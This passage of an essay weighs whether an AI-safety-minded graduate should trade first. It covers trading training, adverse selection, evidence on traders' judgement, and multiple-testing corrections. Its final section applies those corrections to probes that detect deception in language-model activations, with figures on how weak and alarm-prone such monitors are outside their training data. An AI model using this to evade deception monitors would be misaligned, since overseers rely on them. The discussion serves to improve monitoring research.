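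The evidence about founders is weaker. The trader estimates that there are 20 to 40 somewhat successful attempts a year, while *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that people found a few dozen organisations a year at most and that perhaps only a few have much impact. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and both are guesses. Even if the lower one is right, the reason could be too few founders, too few good ideas or too little support for existing founders.

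The claim therefore holds up fairly well if "organisations" means people who can judge, manage and start projects. It doesn't show that extra money is useless, nor is it a good reason to take just any safety job. An organisation that can't absorb more people will fill the job with or without the graduate, who mostly displaces another applicant.

The calculation should include both effects. Suppose a funder would pay $500,000 for a year of the graduate's work and $400,000 for a year of the runner-up's, so the graduate adds $100,000 by taking the job. If m = 1, the graduate should trade, because donations averaging $240,000 a year are worth more. If m = 0.25 because extra money is hard to use well, those donations are worth only $60,000, and the graduate should take the safety job. The answer changes at m = 0.42, and no one can currently estimate m precisely enough to say whether it is above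 or below that.

The case for direct work is much clearer if the graduate can do one of the scarce jobs. lukeprog expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. If the graduate's judgement made that money 1% more useful, they would add the equivalent of $300,000, which is more than the average yearly donation in the best-paid case. Some of these jobs are open to people straight out of university, though another commenter noted that the recent graduates lukeprog gave as examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. However, Alexander no longer urges friends to apply for such jobs, because he has seen organisations plead for staff and then turn down thousands of capable applicants.

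### The case for trading first

Savings are the most dependable part of K, and they are worth more when grantmakers are scarce. A former trader with $300,000 in savings could run a one-person project for two years at Balsa's cost per analyst, without waiting for a funder to assess someone with no track record. 80,000 Hours thinks a successful trader can also act as an "angel donor", funding promising projects early so that larger funders can expand the ones that work.

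A trader's money can also be independent of AI companies. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of these companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value them. Redwood's investigation of OpenAI is a good example, because Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, were early investors in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, although they have moved that stake into a non-profit. A group that investigates AI companies has good reason to want some donors with no financial stake in the result.

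Independent donors might also keep the field going if AI shares collapse, but this seems a weaker argument for trading than the case for independent scrutiny, which doesn't depend on a crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. But even after an 80% fall from the listing price, the Anthropic founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion, far more than traders are likely to contribute. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that money might matter less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. A crash could also hurt the wider economy, including trading firms.

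Finally, a trader has a job to fall back on. The trader who joined MATS expects that most people could return to their old job, or a similar one, after six to twelve months in safety. Knowing this, a person can attempt something riskier, such as starting an organisation. The graduate doesn't have this security yet, but may not need five years to get it. They could ask the trading firm to hold the offer for a year while they try safety work.

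### The case against

Timing is the most serious problem. lukeprog reports that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect AI systems to take over AI research and development completely within a year or two. They may be wrong, and they work in places where people tend to believe in fast progress. But even a modest chance that they are right makes five years of preparation look risky because, as noted above, the skills only become useful at the end. Even if AI develops more slowly, a graduate who does trade has a reason to give early. If the expected donations from Anthropic's staff arrive from 2027, a donation in 2031 will probably add less than one made now.

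Learning little about AI safety on a trading desk reduces K and probably makes the trader's donations less effective. A donor has to know the field to find the gaps that large funders miss, and a trader has limited time to learn it while working 45 to 60 hours a week, which 80,000 Hours considers typical. Without that knowledge, the obvious choice is to give to a well-known organisation, where an extra dollar probably matters least.

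Some people argue that the field's shortage of experienced staff favours trading first, because the graduate would come back more senior. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, so a trader who has spent several years managing people might do that job well. But organisations struggle to find people who have both experience and a real understanding of the field. Five years of trading doesn't provide that understanding, and it provides management experience only if the trader gets to manage people.

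### How many people keep to the plan

Many people who intend to donate or to switch later probably don't, and there is little evidence about how many. 80,000 Hours says a number of people it has advised went into trading and made large donations, but it doesn't say in its review how many others gave less than they had planned. GiveWell's early history doesn't help much, because the six friends who stayed in finance hadn't necessarily planned to leave.

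The best available figure comes from MATS, which reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded safety organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that other fellowships probably do worse, since MATS is unusually prestigious. MATS participants had also already chosen to spend months on safety research, whereas a new trader has only said that they will do so one day. So 80% is probably too high for a graduate who plans to trade first.

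Even a 15% chance of giving up donating after each year would cut the graduate's expected donations over five years from $1.2 million to about $795,000, and the break-even point from $240,000 to $159,000. The chance of never moving into safety reduces K in the same way. If that chance is one in two, the skills are worth half as much to the field as they would be if the move were certain.

80,000 Hours suggests that people who doubt their resolve make public commitments or find a community of other donors. This may well help them keep donating, which gets easier as pay rises, but higher pay also makes it harder to leave trading. In the example, moving to a safety job that pays $150,000 would cut the graduate's pay by $50,000 a year at the end of the first year and by $850,000 a year at the end of the fifth.

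## Learning to make decisions under uncertainty on a trading desk

K, the value that a trading job adds to later safety work, depends on what trading firms teach. Ricki Heicklen, who traded American shares at Jane Street for two and a half years and now runs courses on trading, told the podcaster McKenzie in *How the Smart Money teaches trading with Ricki Heicklen* that firms look for raw intelligence and train people in-house, because hardly anyone can learn to trade elsewhere. Firms don't want to share what they know, and people learn trading much more easily by doing it than by reading about it.

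### Mock trading

Jane Street's *Our Trading Internship* describes a typical day in which interns spend the morning on a project with a full-time trader as their mentor, then take a class on a subject such as complicated financial products or poker. In the afternoon they attend a workshop, then trade in teams on a scenario constructed by the firm's traders. In Jane Street's *Get to Know Us*, one trader says new full-time traders spend a month learning two programming languages while they start work on a desk, followed by mock trading and after-hours sessions in which different desks explain what they do. Interns at Optiver, another trading firm, work in teams on a model that predicts the price of share-index futures. These sources are recruitment pages, so they are more reliable about the timetable than about how much interns and new traders learn.

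Heicklen's courses open with an exercise that Kris, a former Susquehanna trader, recognises as classic mock trading. Heicklen writes a contract that will pay the total number of siblings of everyone in the room, and students start trading it before she has explained much. In a room of twenty people, a student with three siblings who guesses that the other nineteen people have 1.5 each on average would value the contract at 31.5. The student might then bid 28 and offer at 35, as a market maker would.

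A pair of prices is more informative than a single number because the gap between them shows how unsure the student is. It also discourages exaggeration, since the student doesn't know whether the next person will want to buy or sell. A classmate who disagrees and thinks the total is about 40 can bet on it by buying at 35, and each of them stands to lose money if they are wrong.

Heicklen forces her students to trade, because sensible people would often refuse to in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. On each turn, a student must either improve on the best price available or trade at it. Later she drops this rule, and students come up one by one to write their number of siblings on the board while the others keep trading. When somebody writes a seven, most students try to work out how much they have just made or lost, and Heicklen tells them off. She wants them to cancel their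 outstanding offers first, because a faster classmate can now buy from them at a price that is too low. Then they should buy, and only then work out exactly what the contract is worth.

Once students can cancel their orders, they have good reason to stop trading with each other. Heicklen therefore flips a coin every minute, buying at the best offer on heads and selling to the best bid on tails. These trades aren't based on any information about siblings, so every student wants to trade with Heicklen, and they compete by offering better prices. Students learn that a market maker's profit depends heavily on who the customers are.

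She also teaches that a roughly right answer now is often worth more than an exact one later, since the first trader to react takes most of the profit. This advice is sound for trading on news, but less useful when nobody is racing and a mistake would do a lot of damage.

Students on Heicklen's courses write trading bots too, and are often sure that their bot will make money. She told McKenzie, in *Think like a trader, with Ricki Heicklen*, that she responds by setting up a market in which the bot ought to profit, and that more often than not it fails and the student has no idea why. She then has the student predict in writing what the bot will do in particular conditions, creates those conditions, and compares the result with the prediction. They think of explanations for any difference and test those as well. Because the prediction is written down, the student can't decide afterwards that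 they had expected the result.

Agustin Lebron, the former Jane Street trader who doubted the AI companies' pitch to quants, recommends something similar for decisions in general. According to an Astral Codex Ten review (2023) of his book *The Laws of Trading*, he advises people to write down their reasons when they make a decision, so that the outcome can't change how they remember it.

Written reasons also let a desk judge a decision separately from its outcome. A trader who takes even-money bets with a 60% chance of winning will lose about four in ten of them, and a manager who looks only at results would criticise a good decision each time. The manager would do better to consider what the trader knew at the time and whether the price was good given that knowledge. Traders don't always judge themselves this way. According to the same review, some go into trading for intellectual validation,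 and treat making $10 million in a year as proof that they are cleverer than a colleague who made $8 million. Heicklen, however, credits Jane Street with teaching her to be loud about her mistakes, which she thinks most people endorse but find hard to do in front of others.

### Figgie and poker

Jane Street invented the card game Figgie to train its interns. Four players share a 40-card deck with one suit of twelve cards, two of ten and one of eight, but nobody knows which suit is which. The goal suit is the other suit of the same colour as the twelve-card suit, so if there are twelve spades, the goal suit is clubs. Players have four minutes to buy and sell cards by calling out prices. At the end, each card in the goal suit earns its holder ten chips, and whoever has the most of them also wins a bonus of 100 or 120 chips.

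A player who receives five spades might suspect that spades is the long suit and start buying clubs. The others see someone paying a lot for clubs and have to decide whether that person knows something. A trade can also benefit both sides. Suppose clubs is the goal suit, and Ana has five clubs while Ben has one. Ben's card is worth ten chips to him, but it would also improve Ana's chance of winning the bonus, so she can pay him more than ten and still come out ahead, at the expense of the two players who didn't trade.

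A former Jane Street trader who helped to run the internship, and who won the firm's Figgie championship in 2021, thinks the game teaches decision-making under uncertainty more efficiently than poker. His main complaint is that poker players rarely find out whether they were right for the right reasons. Most people fold without showing their cards, so he estimates that players see only about two hands an hour. Figgie players see everyone's cards after every round. With three opponents and twelve rounds an hour, each player gets 36 chances to work out why an opponent acted as they did.

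Poker is also slow. Good players fold about three quarters of their hands immediately and then wait, while Figgie players have something to do for most of each four-minute round. People on poker forums generally say it takes 500 to 1,000 hours to become good, or three to six months of full-time work, which is longer than the interns' eleven weeks.

He also objects that poker stakes can grow several hundredfold within a hand. He thinks traders should learn to tolerate risk, but he would teach that separately, because a frightened beginner learns the other lessons badly. His other objection is that bluffing has no natural counterpart in quantitative trading.

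Some poker players who read his argument were not persuaded. One former professional thought the unclear feedback was useful practice for real life, where people seldom learn whether they lost through bad luck or bad judgement. For this player, the hard part of poker was controlling emotions well enough to keep following a good strategy while losing. Figgie's defender has since partly changed his mind. He still prefers to teach each skill separately first, but now thinks people can learn a great deal from poker if they concentrate on spotting and exploiting their opponents' mistakes. He also thinks he spent too long trying to play in the theoretically correct way.

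Some AI safety researchers have tried Figgie. A participant in the sixth round of MATS reported that most of the group made clearly bad decisions for the first six or seven games and played barely acceptably after ten to fifteen. The participant still found the game educational, mostly about trading and how prices form. Another experienced player thought it was impractical outside a trading firm, because opponents' actions are only informative once the opponents are quite skilled. These are impressions from people who enjoy such games, and they are much better evidence that Figgie teaches trading than that it improves other kinds of judgement.

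### A sale that looks profitable

McKenzie asked Heicklen for one sentence of advice about markets, and Heicklen chose adverse selection, the risk that the person trading with you knows more than you do. This risk makes market makers wary of anonymous buyers, and its effect can be large even in a simple bet.

Suppose a trader thinks an event is 60% likely and offers to sell, for $65, a claim that pays $100 if it happens. The claim is worth $60 on average, so the trader expects to make $5 on each sale. But one potential buyer in five knows the outcome and will buy only if the event will happen. The others know nothing about the outcome and buy half the time either way.

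If the event is going to happen, the chance that a randomly chosen person buys is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it isn't, the chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. By Bayes' rule, once someone buys, the probability of the event is

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69%.

The trader has sold something worth about $69 for $65, and loses $4.23 on average. The table shows where the money goes if the trader makes the same kind of offer to one person on each of 100 separate events.

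| Potential buyers | Average number who buy | Trader's average result per sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 who know the answer | 12 | −$35 | −$420 |
| 80 who don't | 40 | +$5 | +$200 |
| All 100 | 52 | −$4.23 | −$220 |

The trader's 60% estimate was correct throughout. The mistake was calculating the profit on an average offer, when the trader only gets paid on the offers that people accept.

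Raising the price may not help. At $70 the trader would make a small profit if the uninformed people kept buying half the time, but some of them would probably find the claim too expensive. If they bought only a quarter of the time, the event would be 75% likely after a sale, and the trader would lose $5 on average instead of $4. Knowing who the customers are helps much more. If one person in ten knew the answer, instead of one in five, the original sale at $65 would roughly break even.

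The same reasoning explains why market makers need a gap between their prices. Suppose the people who don't buy can sell to the trader instead. Those who know the event won't happen will always sell, so after someone sells, the event is only 50% likely. The trader would have to bid below $50 and offer above $69 to make any money, even though the best estimate of the claim's value is $60.

Traders don't know how many of the people they deal with are better informed, and have to infer it from prices. Astral Codex Ten reproduces an example from Lebron's book. A trader's model values a South African mining share at 54.35 rand. The only other market maker, Jo, is bidding 53.50 and offering at 54.00, so she seems to value it at about 53.75. Her prices are 0.50 apart and the trader's would have been 0.20 apart, so Lebron gives her estimate 40% as much weight as the trader's own. The combined estimate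 is (54.35 + 0.4 × 53.75) / 1.4 = 54.18. Buying from Jo at 54.00 still looks worthwhile, but the expected profit is about half what the trader would have calculated from the model alone.

After the trader buys 1,000 shares, Jo withdraws her prices for a few minutes. If she comes back offering 10,000 shares at almost the same price, the purchase has not changed her mind, and the trader should suspect that she knows more. If she comes back with higher prices, she has taken the purchase seriously, and the trader will wish they had bought more. Lebron's weighting is only a rule of thumb, because Jo may have set her prices far apart because she fears informed traders rather than because she doubts her estimate. But a trader who works through cases like this gets daily practice at moving partway towards someone else's opinion.

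### Adverse selection outside markets

Heicklen thinks the same reasoning applies far beyond finance. In her part of New York, an empty parking space usually has a fire hydrant beside it or a sign forbidding parking that day. An empty table in a busy food court suggests that the food is worse there. Tomatoes at the front of a pile are the ones other shoppers looked at and left. McKenzie adds job applicants, because the people still looking for work are the ones other employers haven't hired. In each case something is available partly because other people passed it over, and a person who treats it as a random sample will expect too much.

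In *Toward a Broader Conception of Adverse Selection*, Heicklen argues that an opportunity is usually somewhat worse than it looked before one asked why it was available. It may still be well worth taking, just as eating at the emptier restaurant is better than going hungry. The essay's original title suggested that any trade a person gets to make is a poor one, and Heicklen changed it because readers thought she was denying that trades can benefit both sides.

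Some readers objected that she had stretched the term too far. Economists use it for cases where one side knows more than the other, but the leftovers from a big dinner are worse because people ate the best dishes first. Others pointed out that most everyday purchases, such as a pint of milk, are good for the buyer. Both points are fair, and the idea is most useful where people compete for something scarce. It is of little use to a shopper buying goods that a factory can keep producing.

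Heicklen also describes when to worry less. An opportunity is safer if few others have had a chance to take it, or if there is a good explanation for why it exists. For example, she suggests asking a driver who is pulling out of a parking space why they are leaving. One person's lack of interest can also be good news for another when the two want different things. A student who wants more of the teacher's attention should be pleased to get into the class that nobody else chose.

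People who learn to look for adverse selection may start to see it everywhere and turn down good opportunities. A commenter on Heicklen's essay gave the example of Michael Burry, an investor who began buying shares in the software company Avant! at $12 in 2001, after a criminal case against it. He kept buying as others sold and the price fell to $2. A buyer then took over the company at $22 a share. Burry could reasonably ignore the sellers because he had studied the company in great detail, but someone who had only learned to distrust bargains would have stayed away.

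Some evidence also suggests that people can learn to allow for selection without working at a trading firm. *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory* (Ali, Mihm and colleagues, 2021) compared two-player games in which one player sometimes had private information with games in which neither player did. Behaviour differed sharply between the two, which suggests that the players were allowing for selection. They responded more strongly to selection that worked against them than to selection in their favour, and the experimenters traced this difference to how people learn from feedback. So a trading desk probably sharpens an instinct that many people already have, and the part of the lesson that gets neglected may be noticing when selection works in one's favour.

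### How good is traders' judgement?

If working on a trading desk improves people's judgement, professional traders should do better than others on tests of it. Several researchers have checked, and the results are mostly disappointing.

Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, studied a mistake people make when they dislike losses more than they like gains and check their results too often. They expected professionals to be much less prone to it than students, because earlier work had found that experienced market participants avoid some other errors. They recruited 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 undergraduates at the University of Maryland.

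In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units and chose how much to bet on a lottery. They had a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times their stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. The average gain was a sixth of the stake, so anyone who cared only about expected value would have bet all 100 units in every round. Some participants bet one round at a time and saw each result. Others chose one stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

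Seeing results together makes the lottery look more attractive to someone who dislikes losses. A single round loses money two times in three, but three rounds together lose money 8 times in 27, or about 30% of the time. Suppose a person gives losses δ times as much weight as gains. A single round is worth playing if 2.5/3 is greater than 2δ/3, or δ is below 1.25. For three rounds together, the limit is about 1.56. A person with δ = 1.4 would refuse each bet separately but accept all three as a package, although the odds of each bet are the same.

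| Average bet, out of 100 | Result after every round | Combined result after three rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| Students | 51 | 62.5 | 12 |

How often participants saw their results affected the traders more than twice as much as the students. When participants later bet their own winnings, traders who saw combined results staked about 60% of their winnings, compared with under 40% for traders who saw each result separately.

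However, the traders who saw combined results bet significantly more than the students who did, which was the better choice on average. In the other group, the gap between traders and students was small enough to be chance. The sample also differs from the staff of a modern quantitative firm. The participants worked on a trading floor more than twenty years ago, and some were brokers, clerks or exchange staff, although Haigh and List found no significant difference between the types of worker. The typical trader earned about $40 for 25 minutes, a reasonable wage but far less than the sums at risk on a desk.

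*Myopic Loss Aversion* was followed by a field experiment from the same researchers in which professional traders made the same mistake, so the result doesn't seem to depend on an artificial lottery. But studies of housing and share markets have found much less loss aversion among professionals than among others, or none. Experience may help traders with the decisions they make most often without changing how they feel about losses in general.

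*Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy et al., 2003) used a computer task to measure how strongly 107 traders in four organisations believed they could influence things beyond their control. Traders with stronger "illusions of control" got lower ratings from their managers and earned less. This fits the idea that traders with good judgement do better, but it doesn't show that trading improves judgement, because the study compared traders with one another and didn't follow them over time. The researchers argue that a trader's working environment encourages illusions of control, which would make the job a poor way to overcome them.

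Overconfidence matters even more for someone who wants to become well calibrated. Researchers often test it by asking people for ranges that should contain the true answer nine times in ten, and counting how often they do. *Overconfidence of professionals and lay men* (Glaser, Langer and Weber, 2005) reports two studies of traders and investment bankers at international banks. According to a summary by LeCompte, the 33 traders and 90 investment bankers gave ranges that were too narrow, and were more overconfident than advanced finance students.

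Critics have argued that results like this may only show that people know different amounts and make random errors. In *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2013), Glaser, Langer and Weber addressed this objection with a new measure and still found stable differences in overconfidence between individuals. Other psychologists doubt that the trait is so stable, since a person can be overconfident on one kind of task and not on another. If overconfidence is fairly stable, it would be hard to train away on a desk. An overconfident trader would also remain exposed to adverse selection, because people who are too sure of their own estimate pay too little attention to what someone else's willingness to trade implies.

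A weakness of these studies is that they compare different groups of people at one moment, so the bankers may have been more overconfident than the students before they entered a bank. The samples also come from banks and exchanges, and traders may be better calibrated at firms that make interns quote ranges every afternoon. But no comparable test shows that they are. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that a trader's probabilities are well calibrated, and could easily check by asking for thirty forecasts.

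### Do the habits carry over?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements for trusting it. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues an expert sees predict what happens next, and the expert needs long practice with good feedback to learn those cues. An expert's confidence is not evidence that either requirement is met.

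A market maker who has seen thousands of large orders in the same few shares may well meet both requirements when judging whether the next order comes from an informed buyer. They meet neither when guessing a share's price in five years or which safety agenda will matter in a decade.

Explicit habits, such as writing down a prediction, might carry over from trading to other work better than intuition does. Psychologists have found little far transfer, in which training in one area improves performance in a very different one. Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) reviewed research on chess, music and memory training. The benefits for other mental abilities were small or absent, and tended to shrink in the better-designed studies. Similarly, the former poker professional rarely used anything from poker elsewhere, even after thousands of hours of play, and concluded that playing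 poker mostly improves people's poker.

Statistical rules may be an exception. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) found in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking About Everyday Problems* that people reasoned better about ordinary situations after a short lesson on why large samples are more reliable than small ones. A teacher can also state adverse selection as a rule in one sentence and illustrate it with parking spaces, so it is probably more likely to carry over than a feel for prices. But if rules are the part that carries over, a student doesn't need years on a trading desk to learn them, since Heicklen's course takes four days and costs about $2,000.

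Even if the skills learned in trading transfer perfectly, they may not be the skills that other work needs. One reader of the case for Figgie objected that it treated learning to trade and learning to think as the same thing. The reader argued that most interesting decisions are less adversarial than trading. Someone whose car won't start has to come up with possible causes, and someone designing a product has to think of features worth building and decide how much to spend on finding out more, but neither faces an opponent trying to profit from their mistakes.

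Figgie's defender agreed that he had conflated several teaching aims and that trading leaves out some parts of good thinking. But he maintained that someone choosing which feature to build can still learn from adverse selection. He presumably meant that if an obvious feature doesn't exist yet, there may be a reason. This is a good answer, but it only helps someone judge an idea they already have. Market participants usually start with a well-defined question, such as what a claim is worth, whereas the reader's examples depend on first finding the question or the explanation. Mock trading gives people little practice at that, although the research side of a trader's job gives them more.

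He also said he was planning a long post on what trading internships fail to teach, including how the training can spoil people's intuitions about other things. He does not seem to have published it under the title he proposed. The post would be especially useful to people leaving finance, because someone who taught the interns is well placed to know which lessons mislead them later.

Another experienced Figgie player learned to make better judgements without working on a trading desk. For about nine months, they read the financial news obsessively, made specific predictions about how stories would develop, and looked for the cause whenever a prediction was wrong. They also put probabilities on everyday events, such as a 65% chance of getting home within fifteen minutes, and recorded the results. The player's own account is the only evidence that this worked, but anyone already working in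 AI safety can try it without changing jobs.

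## Using trading research methods in AI safety experiments

Explicit rules seem to carry over to new work better than intuition does, and much of what people on trading desks know about research consists of such rules. Some of the rules are useful in AI safety almost unchanged, because people in both fields try many ideas on noisy data, and some of those ideas will look good by luck.

Suppose a former trader wants to find out whether a language model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, reveal when it is being deceptive. The trader could train a probe, a small classifier (often a logistic regression) that learns to tell deceptive answers from honest ones using these numbers. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen deceptive answer above a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect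 probe scores 1.

### The research cycle

| Step | On a trading desk | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A pension fund's orders barely move prices, except in one holding | Activations in the middle layers differ between deceptive and honest answers |
| Cheap first test | Check a few dozen past trades by hand and fit a linear regression | Train one probe on 100 labelled answers and read the ones it gets wrong |
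| Held-out data | Predict price moves in months that played no part in the fitting | Score answers from scenarios that played no part in the training |
| Small live trial | Trade at a size where a loss is cheap | Run the probe on real conversations without acting on its warnings |
| Decision | Trade more, fix the model or stop | Use the probe as an alarm, fix it or drop it |

Ron Minsky, who hosts Signals and Threads, thinks people need to try ideas quickly because "most of the ideas are bad". Cho says that a study that took her a week ten years ago would now take ten minutes. Minsky also wants researchers to be able to rerun an old study exactly. Otherwise, someone who makes one small change and gets a better result can't tell whether it came from that change or from other changes in the data and code since the original study.

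A first test of the probe might take an afternoon. The trader should also check whether something trivial, such as answer length, predicts deception as well as the probe does. If the deceptive answers in the dataset are longer, the probe may only have learned to measure length.

Held-out data are a fair test only if they differ from the training data as much as future data will, and in markets future data can differ a lot. Cho says a financial crisis seems to happen roughly every year, and after an event like the pandemic the old patterns may no longer hold. According to Jane Street's *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*, the firm's own trades also change the data its researchers model. Traders who understand a simple model can adjust it by hand after a shock. Cho says this gets much harder with large neural networks, so researchers have to be extremely strict about keeping training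 and test data apart.

Probes also perform worse under new conditions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained and tested on the same kind of data scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception probe scored only 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 in three settings that its training data didn't cover. Probes trained directly on those settings scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the activations contained the information, but the original probe had learned a pattern that didn't carry over. The trader should hold out whole scenarios for testing, because randomly chosen answers would be too similar to the training data.

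A live trial can reveal problems that a test on past data misses. For a probe, these are mostly false alarms. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the best of five deception probes had an AUROC of 0.722 on unfamiliar data. When its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of honest answers, it caught 7.5% of the deceptive ones. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, 100,000 answers would produce about 1,000 false alarms and seven or eight real catches. A probe can therefore be clearly better than guessing and still be useless as an alarm, just as trading on a correct forecast can earn less than the trades cost.

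Like Heicklen's students with their bots, the trader should write something down before the trial starts, in this case the result that would make them stop.

### False winners

Researchers rarely try only one probe. Testing twenty layers with five ways of combining the activations gives 100 variants. Suppose they are all worthless, and the researcher counts a result as a success if luck would produce it only 5% of the time. If the variants are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, with 20 variants and over 99% with 100. The chance was 37% for the twenty trading strategies discussed earlier because they had to pass a stricter threshold of two standard deviations.

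The best of the worthless variants will also look impressive. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for how far above zero the best of N worthless strategies will lie on average, measured in standard errors:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and γ is about 0.577. The formula gives roughly 1.6 for ten strategies and 2.5 for a hundred. Someone who saw the best of the hundred and didn't know about the other 99 would think luck had less than a 1% chance of producing a result that good.

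The paper applies this to the Sharpe ratio, which is the information ratio with a safe asset as the benchmark. With five years of data, the best of 45 worthless strategies will on average have an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 1, which the industry considers good. The chance that the best strategy reaches 1 is about 44%, so Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they call such a result almost guaranteed. That chance is still worryingly high, and a computer can try 45 strategies in moments.

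They also generated about four years of random daily prices and looked for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of the trade, how long to hold the position, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard calculation put the chance that it was worthless at under 1%, although it was certain to be worthless because the prices were random.

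Searches can be much larger than they look. Seven yes-or-no choices in designing a strategy produce 128 variants. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) adds that choosing the metric or the cut-off after seeing the data also counts as searching, although researchers rarely list these choices among their tests.

### Allowing for the search

Bailey and colleagues' simplest remedy is for researchers to report how many variants they tried. Without that number, nobody can judge how much of the result is luck. They also recommend using more data as the number of variants grows, and estimating how many of the variants are independent, since twenty nearly identical strategies don't provide twenty separate chances of a lucky result.

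Bailey and colleagues warn that holding out data isn't enough to prevent overfitting. If a researcher checks 100 variants against the held-out data and keeps the best, those data no longer provide an independent test. Cho worries that this could happen collectively at Jane Street without anyone noticing, if several people explore similar ideas, even if each believes only held-out results. The safest test uses data that didn't exist when the strategy was chosen. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on new data six months later.

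Another check is the probability of backtest overfitting. The researcher divides the data into, say, eight blocks, picks the best variant on four of them, and sees how it ranks on the other four. The researcher repeats this for all 70 ways of choosing the four blocks. If the variants are all worthless, the winner lands in the bottom half about half the time. *Backtesting and Validation*, a set of course notes, teaches students to reject a strategy if the winner lands there more than 5% of the time.

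*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) combines several corrections in one figure. It compares a strategy's Sharpe ratio with the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average, whereas an ordinary test compares it with zero. According to CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts, the calculation also uses the length of the record, how much the Sharpe ratios varied between strategies, and how far the returns depart from a normal distribution. The distribution matters because a strategy that earns a little on most days and very rarely loses a large amount can have an excellent Sharpe ratio until the first large loss.

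The same idea applies to the probe. With 50 deceptive and 50 honest answers, a worthless probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.058. The last column of the table uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of variants.

| Independent variants tried | Chance of at least one false success | Average best AUROC from luck | AUROC needed after correction |
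|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Suppose the best of 100 probes scores 0.66. This would be strong evidence if the trader had planned to test only that probe, because a worthless probe scores that high about 0.3% of the time. But the best of 100 independent, worthless probes would score 0.65 on average, and would reach 0.66 about one time in four. If the probes are so similar that they amount to only ten independent ones, the chance falls to about 3%, and the result is worth following up.

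To follow up, the trader would leave the winning probe unchanged and score it once on 200 new answers, half of them deceptive. A worthless probe would score above 0.57 only one time in twenty, and no correction is needed because only one probe is now being tested. Safety researchers can often generate new answers the same day, whereas traders have to wait for the market to produce new data.

### The same mistake in AI research

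In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents report many false patterns when they search other models' behaviour. An agent might look for dishes whose recipes a model makes longer in French than in English, or for prompts that lead an image generator to draw mostly orange cats. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tested several existing search methods that relied on the agent's judgement rather than statistical tests. They tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that roughly 40% to 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the method.

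Using half of the queries to search for patterns and the other half to test the patterns found reduced the share of false patterns to around the 10% target. It also led to 36% fewer true discoveries from the same number of queries.

The test will be familiar to traders because it treats evidence as money won by betting. For each pattern, the researcher starts with $1 and bets against the claim that there is no pattern, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. If the search can report up to 100 patterns and the target is 10%, the $1 must grow to at least $1,000 for a single discovery, or at least $100 each for ten discoveries. Madras and colleagues also developed a method called DISCO, which bases the threshold on the number of patterns the agent actually tests, not the maximum it could have tested. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same target.

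Companies can also benefit from selection when they compete on a public ranking. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average. The versions probably differed, so some of the advantage may have been real. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the site, so they have an interest in the rules, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on that.

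Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, run the same risk when they search many components for the one that best explains a behaviour. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends reporting intervals corrected for this search alongside the uncorrected estimates, so readers can see how much difference the search makes.

Corrections like these hardly affect a very strong result. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 at every model size it covers, far higher than luck could plausibly produce. The remaining doubt is about what the probe has detected.

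### When no test settles the question

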